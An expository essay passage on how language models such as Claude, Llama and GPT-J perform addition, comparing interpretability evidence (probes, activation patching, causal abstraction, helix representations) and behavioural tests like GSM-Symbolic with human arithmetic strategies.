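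Errors can be much more revealing. *Decade effects in mental addition* (Neth and Payne, 2025) cites research on Chinese abacus experts who calculate in their heads. The experts' mistakes came from misplacing beads on an imagined abacus, and their calculation time depended on the number of steps an abacus would need. It is hard to think of another method that would produce those errors.

Children who learn multiplication by repeated addition sometimes add one time too many or too few, and so get 36 or 28 for 8 × 4. Siegler points out that children make the same kinds of mistake later, when they recall the answers from memory, and so do adults under time pressure. He explains that they came to associate the problem with the wrong answers they once gave. People can therefore keep making an error after they stop using the method that caused it. A model trained on text that people wrote could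 pick up their mistakes in a similar way, without ever using their methods.

An answer of 135 is ambiguous for another reason. A pupil would get it by dropping the carry, but a network that estimates the total and separately works out the last digit, as Anthropic found Claude doing, could also get it if its estimate came out a little low, because 135 has the right last digit and is wrong by exactly ten. An answer of 149 would be stronger evidence, because few other methods lead to it.

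If a model never makes the errors people make, that is only weak evidence against a shared method, since the model may carry more reliably. Frequent errors that no known human strategy would produce are stronger evidence. Psychologists can also check people's errors against timing, because people are slower when a sum needs a carry. Timing doesn't help with a single forward pass, which takes about the same amount of computation for 98 + 47 as for 58 + 31, even though only the first sum needs a carry.

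### Intermediate results that are present

A researcher with access to a model's activations can look for the intermediate results, usually with a probe. To find the carry, she runs the model on several thousand sums and records the activations at one layer. She labels each recording 1 if the units digits add to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. She then trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations and tests it on sums it has not seen. If it gets nearly all of them right, the activations contain enough information to determine the carry.

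A probe may find a carry that the model never computed. Suppose a model is adding 98 and 47, and its activations hold the units digits, 8 and 7, as separate quantities. A probe that can only take weighted sums can still add them and check whether the total is above 9.5, so the probe itself is doing the carrying. It could recover 45, the intermediate result of compensation, just as easily, since 45 is 98 + 47 − 100. A researcher could therefore find the intermediate results of both methods in a network that uses neither.

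The network might also compute a quantity without using it for the answer. For example, a model trained on many worked solutions may represent that a sum needs a carry because this helps it predict the words of an explanation, but compute the total another way.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a partial safeguard called a control task, in which the researcher keeps the same activations but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. For the carry, she could toss a coin once for each pair of units digits and use the result as that pair's label every time it appears. Computing these labels would not help the model, so a probe that learns them must be memorising the pairs, and its success with the real carry is then little evidence that the model computes the carry. If the probe does well on the carry but badly on the coin tosses, memorisation does not explain its success. But a probe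 that adds 8 and 7 itself would also pass this check, because a weighted sum can recover the carry but not a hundred coin tosses.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers never settled how powerful a probe should be. A powerful probe may compute a quantity itself instead of reading it from the network, while a weak one may miss a quantity that the network holds. If a simple probe fails to find the carry, that is evidence against the network storing it in a form the probe can read, but the network may still store it in another form.

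### Intermediate results that the network uses

Geiger and colleagues draw on a philosophical account that sets three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only the first condition. Testing the other two requires interventions, such as when Anthropic replaced Texas features with California ones.

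Ablation is the simplest kind of intervention. The researcher removes part of the activations, for example by zeroing out the direction the probe found, and runs the rest of the network as usual. If the model's answers are then off by ten on sums with a carry but correct on other sums, the model probably needed that part to carry. If every kind of answer gets worse, the part may have had several uses. If nothing changes, the part was probably unused, although other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

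In activation patching, the researcher replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run. She first runs the model on 58 + 31, which needs no carry, and saves the activations that she thinks hold the carry. Then she runs it on 98 + 47 and inserts the saved activations partway through. If she is right, the model should answer 135 instead of 145, as a pupil would after forgetting to carry the 1.

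A colleague who suspects compensation would instead transplant the activations that hold the adjusted second number. Compensation turns 58 + 31 into 60 + 29, so after the transplant the model should compute 100 + 29 and answer 129. The two hypotheses predict different answers, 135 and 129, and neither is correct for either sum, so a match is unlikely to be an accident.

Swaps that should make no difference are also informative. Both 26 + 37 and 98 + 47 carry a 1, so transplanting the carry from the first sum into the second should leave the answer, 145, unchanged. Causal scrubbing, which Asiaee (2026) reviews in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, tests hypotheses by making replacements that should preserve the model's behaviour.

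Researchers have applied such swaps to arithmetic for some time. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann swapped activations between sums such as 78 + 62 and 78 + 93 in an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, to find which layers pass the numbers along.

A successful swap is good evidence that the network uses something like a carry in that place and on those sums. It isn't evidence that the network does the rest of column addition, since it might combine the carry with a tens total that it computed in an unfamiliar way. When a swap fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or direction, or the network may keep a second copy of the carry elsewhere. Only repeated failures, across many places and search methods, begin to suggest that there is no carry. The same reasoning applies when the researcher alters the steps a model writes down instead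 of its activations.

### Matching a whole algorithm

A method usually has several intermediate results, and they have to fit together. Causal abstraction is a formal way of testing this. The researcher writes the proposed method as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. For column addition, these would be the units total, the carry, the tens total and the answer. She also proposes a map that translates the state of the network into values of those variables. Geiger and colleagues give the condition for a match as

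τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the proposed algorithm and τ is the map. L_i is the network after intervention i, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Changing the network, running it and translating the result with τ should give the same values as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that. When this holds for every permitted intervention, Geiger and colleagues say that the network implements the algorithm. Real matches are rarely perfect, so researchers report the percentage of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

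The main example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees, who must say whether two pairs of pictures stand in the same relation. The answer is yes if the pictures match within both pairs, such as two diamonds and two smiling faces, or if they differ within both pairs. An obvious method is to compare the pictures in each pair and then compare the two results. Earlier work by Geiger and others found that a small trained network implements this method. No group of neurons corresponded to the comparison within either pair, however. The network spread each comparison across many neurons, and the researchers found them only after rotating the coordinates used to describe the activations.

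The rotation comes from a training procedure called distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map until swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. This is practical, but the researcher is fitting the map to the result she hopes to see.

### Whether a flexible enough map can find anything

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that if a system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects its states to the computation's states, then implementing a computation is trivial.

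Sutter and colleagues proved a version of this for neural networks in 2025. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under a few assumptions. These are mainly that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some setting of the activations that produces it. By this definition, the same network would implement both column addition and compensation. The map can compute the carry from the preserved digits. When the researcher changes the carry, the map translates the change into whatever activations make the network print 135.

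They also showed that this can happen in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right answer is "Juana". Using flexible maps, they matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, and the swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time. These models had learned nothing, so the ability to do the task came entirely from the maps.

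One response is to allow only simple maps. In the same experiments, linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them, came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, which is how a good test should behave. But the restriction assumes that networks store what they use in a linear form, and there is evidence that some networks store some things in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because the restriction may cause a researcher to miss real structure, but the test is uninformative without it.

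Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and even accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that this explains much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in untested cases. If a child solves the puzzle by comparing pairs, she should also be able to solve it with arrows in place of faces. Likewise, a map that locates a carry in two-digit sums should still predict the effect of swaps when the numbers have three digits or are written as words. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variations on a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

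This is the best answer available, and it is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a map exists, not that it will work on new inputs. But the new inputs need to be different in kind from those used to fit the map, because the random networks still passed when Sutter and colleagues scored their maps on examples held out of the fitting.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a simple linear map can create a false match. Suppose that one direction in the activations separates sums that carry from sums that don't, but the model doesn't use it when it adds. Suppose also that pushing the activations along another direction changes the answer by ten. A linear map can tie the two directions together, even though they are unrelated when the model runs normally. Swapping the "carry" then also changes the answer by ten, and the model outputs 135.

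To show that this happens, they tested a language model for a rule that no competent English speaker follows: the verb is singular when the subject is a man and plural when the subject is a woman. They found a map under which the model seemed to follow it. They then studied the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that gets about 99% of two-digit sums right. Rotations alone had not produced a convincing match, but a slightly more flexible map did. With it, they could in effect switch off the carry in 27 + 64, changing the model's answer from 91 to 81.

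But when they deleted the two dimensions that the map relied on, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. They could also use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no method of carrying would do. They acknowledge that the deletion is strong evidence but not proof, since the model may have compensated for it. The result also doesn't show that Llama has no carry, only that they had not found one with this successful swap. To show that a network carries, a researcher would need the swap to work, the deletion to cause errors in sums that need a carry, and the same search to find nothing when used to look for a carry worth seven.

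## How models add numbers when they answer at once

When a user asks for only the total of 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, has to produce 95 in a single forward pass. Anthropic's researchers described this calculation in March 2025. The model estimates the total and works out the last digit separately but at the same time, whereas a pupil who adds in columns finishes the units before starting on the tens.

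The researchers traced the calculation with the method from their paper *Circuit Tracing*. They built a replacement model by swapping part of the original network for a component that imitates its output but is easier to interpret. They then recorded which features activated which others as the model reached an answer. The resulting diagram describes the replacement model, so it remains a hypothesis about Claude until interventions on Claude itself confirm it. To learn what each feature responds to, they ran all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid. A feature for totals that end in 5 would appear as evenly spaced diagonal stripes.

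### Two paths to 95

On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature activates another for totals near 92. On the exact path, a feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. That feature leads to another for totals ending in 5.

Totals that end in 5 are ten apart, so only 95 is close to the estimate of 92. If the last digit is right, any estimate within 4 of the true total is enough to identify it. The method also needs no separate carry. A pupil adding 36 and 59 in columns adds 3 and 5 to get 8 tens, and has to carry a 1 from the units. The estimate "about 36 plus about 60" uses both whole numbers, so it already includes the extra ten.

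Like many people, Claude has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, and it looks up 6 + 9 where a pupil would recall it. But the pupil uses both digits of 15, writing the 5 and carrying the 1, while Claude's exact path supplies only the 5. People also estimate totals, and some check an answer by its last digit. But none of the human strategies described earlier gets the answer by running an estimate and a last-digit lookup in parallel and combining them. When asked how it adds, Claude describes the school method.

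### The same lookup in other texts

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where Claude had to predict the minute when a measurement would end. The measurement had begun at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so Claude predicted 45.

Another example was a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, and Claude correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit and something else supplies the decade.

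This is good evidence that Claude calculated at least part of the year. If it had recalled the citation, switching one addition feature for another should not have moved the date by exactly three years. The experiment also shows that Claude uses the same lookup for dates as for bare sums, much as a person who knows 6 + 9 can use it anywhere. The researchers leave for future work how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition and which numbers it should add.

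Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step. For example, it completed a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3 with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push Claude towards answering "9" by default, but they also help compute 27 when other features indicate that a multiplication follows. A person would almost certainly go through 9 as well.

### Many partial rules

Researchers outside Anthropic have mostly studied models whose weights anyone can download, and many focus on neurons. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a part made up of thousands of units called neurons, which processes each position separately. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel and colleagues found that in GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 44 layers, attention brought the numbers and the plus sign to the position where the answer would appear,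 and the neurons combined them. For sums up to 99, the correct total usually became the top candidate around layers 32 to 34. For larger sums, it became the top candidate only in the last layer.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined what individual neurons contribute to arithmetic. They gave four models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions of two numbers, and used activation patching to find the parts of each model that mattered. In Llama 3 8B, these parts preserved 96% of the model's preference for the right answer when everything else was set to average values. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough.

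Most of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. For 226 − 68, one of them is strongly active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two equal numbers. No single neuron determines the answer, and 158 gets the highest score because many neurons each raise its score slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

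The researchers could assign a rule to 91% of the most important neurons, though the test is fairly lenient. A neuron counts as following a rule if there is at least 60% overlap between the problems that activate it most and the problems the rule picks out. They used only problems the model had answered correctly, so the 96% applies only to those problems.

The contrast between heuristics and an algorithm seems overstated, because partial rules can combine into an exact procedure. For example, combining a rule for the last digit with an estimate within 4 of the total always gives the right answer.

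People do something similar on multiple-choice tests when they rule out answers that are too large or end in the wrong digit. But they usually use two or three rules, often to avoid calculating, whereas these models combine hundreds of neurons for every sum.

### Numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the activations for a number a fit this formula:

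helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

The periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix of weights fitted to the model's activations. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and the numbers go around that circle once every T steps. The first term, a, grows steadily and stretches the circles into a helix.

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, as when someone moves a clock hand forward. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore call the proposed method the "Clock" algorithm. With a period of 10, each step is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°:

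216° + 324° = 540°, which is the same position as 180°, or 5

With a period of 100, each step is 3.6°:

129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, or 95

The smaller circle helps even though the larger one already gives 95, because numbers on the larger circle are so close together that an error of 4° would turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, and 180° apart on the one with period 2, which only separates odd from even. A slightly inaccurate large circle and a reliable small one together give the right total, just as the rough and exact paths do in Claude.

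A network does not store angles directly, so it would have to combine sines and cosines. One way is the trigonometric identity from Park's example of a small network. For 216° and 324°, it gives

cos 216° cos 324° − sin 216° sin 324° ≈ (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) ≈ −1

which is the cosine of 180°.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed one number in a sum and patched in activations for the original number. In GPT-J, inserting the real activations raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial curve with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not work, which is some evidence that the helix's success isn't just due to its flexibility. In GPT-J, attention mostly in layers 9 to 14 brings the two numbers' helices to the final position, neurons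 in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the total, and later layers turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use identities like the one above to get from two helices to one, but they could not isolate that computation. They note that small networks sometimes add with a rival method called "Pizza", which also uses circles. So they have good evidence for the intermediate results but not for the operation that gives the Clock algorithm its name. The helix for the total also had less effect in Llama, which got 98.0% of the sums right, than in GPT-J and Pythia, which got 80.5% and 77.2%.

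The helix resembles decimal notation, in which the units digit also repeats every ten numbers. People use the period of 2 as well when they apply the rule that an even number plus an odd number is odd. The similarity is in how people and models represent numbers and doesn't extend to how they add them, since people don't ordinarily add digits by multiplying sines and cosines.

### One circuit for each digit

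The addition method taught in school handles each column of digits separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for the same separation in Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The Llama and OLMo models read a number such as 347 as a single token, so their input doesn't separate the columns.

Researchers selected neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column. For example, a neuron that responds the same way to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 may be handling the 7 + 1 in the units column. They then copied one column's neuron activations from one sum into another. In their example, a model adding 347 + 231 (578) answers 573 when it receives the units activations from 261 + 512 (773).

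In Llama 3 8B, the transplant produced exactly the intended number in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates in Llama 3 70B were lower, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Even so, the effect was specific to the intended digit. Transplanting the hundreds in the smaller model raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.23% to 45.79%, while answers with other digits changed gained much less probability. On average, about 60% of the neurons in each layer belonged to one of these circuits, so a transplant can change a large part of a layer.

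This account comes closest to the school method, because the network has separate mechanisms for separate columns. But a pupil works from right to left so that each column can receive a carry, while the network handles the columns in parallel. The main experiments also exclude sums with a carry, such as 36 + 59. Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms, but carries make it hard to treat the columns independently.

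### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement between these accounts disappears when they are applied to the last digit of 36 + 59. Anthropic describes a feature for totals ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would describe neurons that favour such totals, Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe an angle of 180°, and Baeumel and colleagues would describe the output of a circuit for the units digit. All four could be describing the same activity.

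*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that neurons which look like separate heuristics can be parts of a computation on a circle. Setting 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B to zero, about 0.2% of the layer, cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. Two of the neurons deal with whether the total is odd or even. Without those two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring totals of the wrong parity, such as 94 or 96 instead of 95.

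The model uses the same neurons to answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted activations from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and the reverse transplant produced 14. When the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, transplants showed that it had often computed the right sum, in this case 30, and failed only in converting it to a month.

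Some people may use this strategy too, although *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, suggests that they do not. Someone used to writing dates as numbers might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and subtract 12. They would reach the same intermediate result as the model, even if they did not use circles to produce it. Goodfire acknowledges that the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to steer the model's answers, so the explanation is incomplete.

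Other work suggests that the division between rough size and exact remainder is common. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a 2024 study of a version of GPT-2 XL with extra training on arithmetic. In that model, slow waves gave the approximate size of the answer and fast waves gave remainders. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models all develop periodic representations of numbers, although only some kinds of training produce representations that a linear classifier can separate.

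The accounts still differ over the tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues propose a circuit for that column, whereas Claude's rough path estimates the whole total. Without a carry, the two accounts predict the same results, because changing a tens digit from 7 to 9 has the same effect as raising an estimate by 20. A sum with a carry could distinguish them. Suppose a researcher transplants the tens activations from 31 + 52 into 36 + 59. The answer should stay at 95 if those activations hold only the column sum, 3 + 5 = 8, and the units still produce a carry. It should become 85 if they hold an estimate near 83.

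A model may also use more than one method at once. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that what researchers call a single addition circuit is an "interacting plurality" of mechanisms. On that view, a model could use an estimate, several circles and some digit-specific neurons for the same sum, and each research method would find the part it was designed to detect.

### Symbols, word problems and code

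A person who can add 36 and 59 on paper can use the same method when the numbers appear in a story about apples. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tests whether models also reuse their methods across formats. The researchers gave three Llama 3 models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as bare symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied widely with the format. On 2,520 multiplications, the largest model got 75% right as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

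Researchers identified the most important neurons for each of three formats and kept those that were important in all three. Removing these shared neurons badly damaged the model's arithmetic, while removing the same number of random ones had little effect. For problems that a model had solved in one format but not in another, they then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

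The researchers conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from different circuits. The transplant is weaker evidence for this than the numbers make it look, because the successful run may already have computed the answer in those layers. The transplant would then deliver a finished answer rather than repair the calculation. It does show that the later parts of the network read the answer from the same neurons in every format. But those neurons did not always have exactly the same role. For addition, 54% of them fell into the same families of rules in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%.

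The results fit a human pattern in which understanding the question is separate from doing the sum, but they don't show that models get from the question to the sum as people do. The same paper cites other work in which an attention circuit brought the numbers to the final position for simple prompts but failed on word problems and code.

### Counting characters and following shuffles

Two studies of other tasks show how far a model's operations can differ from a person's even when both keep track of the same things. One is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Scott Alexander cited for its helices. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed maximum line width. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46, so the word fits. Adding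 a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Claude has to start a new line.

Claude keeps a character count by adding up the lengths of the tokens, and compares it with the width of earlier lines to estimate the space left. It then compares that space with the length of the next word. Someone at a typewriter would want the same information, but could see the space left without counting. The rotations that Alexander mentioned carry out the first comparison, and several attention heads, each tuned to a different gap, together estimate how many characters remain. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count in the activations with a different one, Claude changed where it broke the line.

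The study describes the same count in two ways. In one, ten features each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. In the other, the count is a position on a curve, and the features mark points along it. This makes it more plausible that neurons and circles are also two descriptions of one mechanism when models add numbers. The study also shows that a probe can mislead, because a simple linear probe predicted the count very accurately even though the count lies on a curve, and that accuracy might suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

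The other study, *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), comes from researchers at MIT and concerns shuffles. They trained models to work out the final order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. An obvious human method is to update the order after every move. Starting from ABC, suppose someone swaps the first two objects, then the last two, and then repeats both swaps:

ABC → BAC → BCA → CBA → CAB

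Instead, some models combined neighbouring moves first. In the example, each pair of swaps moves the first object to the end, so two such moves take ABC to BCA and then to CAB. Combining moves in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, handles eight moves in three rounds, which suits a network with a fixed number of layers. Other models first worked out whether the rearrangements amounted to an odd or even number of swaps. With five objects, this leaves 60 of the 120 possible orders, and the models then used a combining procedure to find the right one.

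Both are shortcuts compared with updating after every move, but combining moves is exact, and mathematicians use it too. Models that learned this method directly tended to generalise better than those that began with odd and even. The researchers trained these models on the shuffling task and leave open whether models use the same mechanisms to follow events in ordinary language.

### Longer sums

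Most of the addition experiments use numbers below 1,000 that the model reads and writes as single tokens. The models tested are much less capable than today's leading ones, and GPT-J dates from 2021. The explanations are partial even within this range. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix captured less of what GPT-J used when it multiplied by 1.5 or divided by 5 than when it added. They also expect that models which read numbers one digit at a time need extra steps to combine the digits.

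Long totals raise a different problem, because a model writes them from left to right. It has to choose the leading digits before it has written the digits to their right, even though those columns may produce a carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, handles carries when it adds three ten-digit numbers. In a shorter sum, such as 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The tens digits add up to 14, which contributes 1.4 hundreds, and the units add up to 11, which contributes another 0.11. Together they contribute 1.51 hundreds, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1.

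When the columns to the right contribute 1.51 to the current column, a pupil carries only the 1. In Qwen's activations, Wen and colleagues found a quantity that varied smoothly with the full amount, 1.51 in this example, as if the model estimated how much was coming from the right and then rounded down. This intermediate result serves as a carry, but the model appears to reach it by approximation. The evidence comes mainly from probes and maps of the last layer, so it shows what the model represents better than it shows how the model computes it.

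Larger models also have trouble with long sums. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that all the leading models it covers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did poorly at adding two numbers as the numbers got longer. This suggests that they were not reliably doing column addition.

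## What errors and altered problems reveal

Tracing how Claude adds 36 and 59 requires access to the network's internals, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. But anyone with an account can give a model problems and note which ones it gets wrong. The drop in accuracy on long sums is evidence of this kind.

A method shows in behaviour through the errors it leads to, the problems it makes harder, and the changes to a problem that affect how well it works. Suppose pupils have to work out how much money Ann should get back when she buys six pens at $2 each with a $20 note. A pupil who subtracts the cost from 20 will do just as well if Ann's name is changed to Omar, and perhaps a little worse if a pen costs $2.35. A pupil who half remembers a similar problem and its answer could go wrong after either change.

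If a model and a person have the same signature, the strength of the evidence for a shared method depends on how likely other methods were to produce it:

strength = P(match, if the method is shared) / P(match, if it is not)

Suppose that people and a model both find longer problems harder. A shared method would almost certainly produce this match, say with a probability of 0.95, but so would nearly any other method, say with a probability of 0.9. The ratio is about 1.06, so the match is very weak evidence of a shared method. If both make an odd mistake that has a probability of 0.3 with a shared method and 0.01 without one, the ratio is 30, which is much stronger evidence. But someone who began with odds of 100 to 1 against a shared method should still think it less likely than not.

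In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues complain that researchers who compare neural networks with people often neglect severe testing. A test is severe if it would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives a minimum requirement that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of finding flaws in the claim.

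### New names, new numbers and irrelevant facts

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known test of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates. They filled each template with 50 combinations of names and numbers to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an added fact that was irrelevant to the answer. They tested 25 models, giving them eight worked examples first and having them write out their steps.

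These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models match a question to similar ones in their training text and imitate the solution steps, rather than reasoning formally. They also suspected that some models had seen the original questions during training, which would explain why most models scored better on the originals than on the variants.

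Arithmetic mistakes explain only part of the decline. On the questions with two extra conditions, Gemma got 97.1% of the calculations it wrote out right. At that rate, it would get five calculations in a row right about 86% of the time, but it answered only 41.8% of the questions correctly.

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov objected to the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact, although a score on 100 questions also depends on luck. Some variation between the 50 tests is also to be expected. If Gemma had an independent 79.1% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of its scores would be

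√(100 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 4.1 questions

Its scores actually varied less than this, with a standard deviation of about 3.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their comparison of old and new questions is not statistically significant on the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a question will always get it right, whatever the names, and someone who doesn't will always get it wrong. Gemma was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same question, even when only the names changed. Their view fairly describes an ideal reasoner, but real pupils make slips, and the study tested no pupils. The dispute matters for the small drops in the table's second column, but not for the effect of adding an irrelevant fact, which lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points.

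In one question with an irrelevant fact added, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing models eight worked variants of the same question, without the irrelevant fact, did not generally prevent such errors, although it helped some of the weaker models a lot.

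The models identified the quantities, doubled the right one and added correctly, so they were not simply recalling an answer. Their mistake was in turning the story into a sum, as though they had to use every number in it. Children do this too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils combined the numbers and gave an age. School problems rarely contain numbers that the solution doesn't need, so pupils and models could both have learned to use them all. The kiwi mistake is therefore evidence that the models didn't read carefully, but not that their method differs from a human one.

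### Getting it right every time

These results are from 2024, and the stronger models were already less fragile. Adding two conditions to a problem did not hurt o1-preview's performance. Researchers have to search deliberately to find weaknesses in current models.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 new questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It includes only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. The questions are in groups of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each group has one question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout.

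The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 85.8%. The best of them, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Random errors can produce a drop like this even if a model doesn't depend on superficial details. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would give four correct answers in a row about 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row about 61% of the time. To show that wording matters, a researcher would have to find that a model reliably answers one version of a problem correctly and reliably fails another. If it fails the same version only sometimes, randomness in how it chooses tokens may explain the failure.

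Kelly and colleagues also report that 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text and symbols. A model that misjudges which mugs are steaming may still count them the way a person would. The exam is therefore a good measure of whether someone can rely on a model, but weaker evidence about how models do mathematics.

Repeated attempts at a problem could help distinguish models from people, because their mistakes seem to vary in different ways. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025), on English standardised tests, describes people's mistakes as clustering around what they haven't studied, and attributes others to fatigue and habit. A model could switch between right and wrong answers to the same question when the instructions or the order of the options change slightly. Wording can also confuse a person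 who knows how to solve a problem, but the order of the options shouldn't matter much to someone who works out the answer before looking at them.

### Larger puzzles

Another approach is to make a problem bigger without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. There is a simple method for any number of discs. To move N discs, move the top N − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the N − 1 discs on top of it. This takes

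2^N − 1 moves

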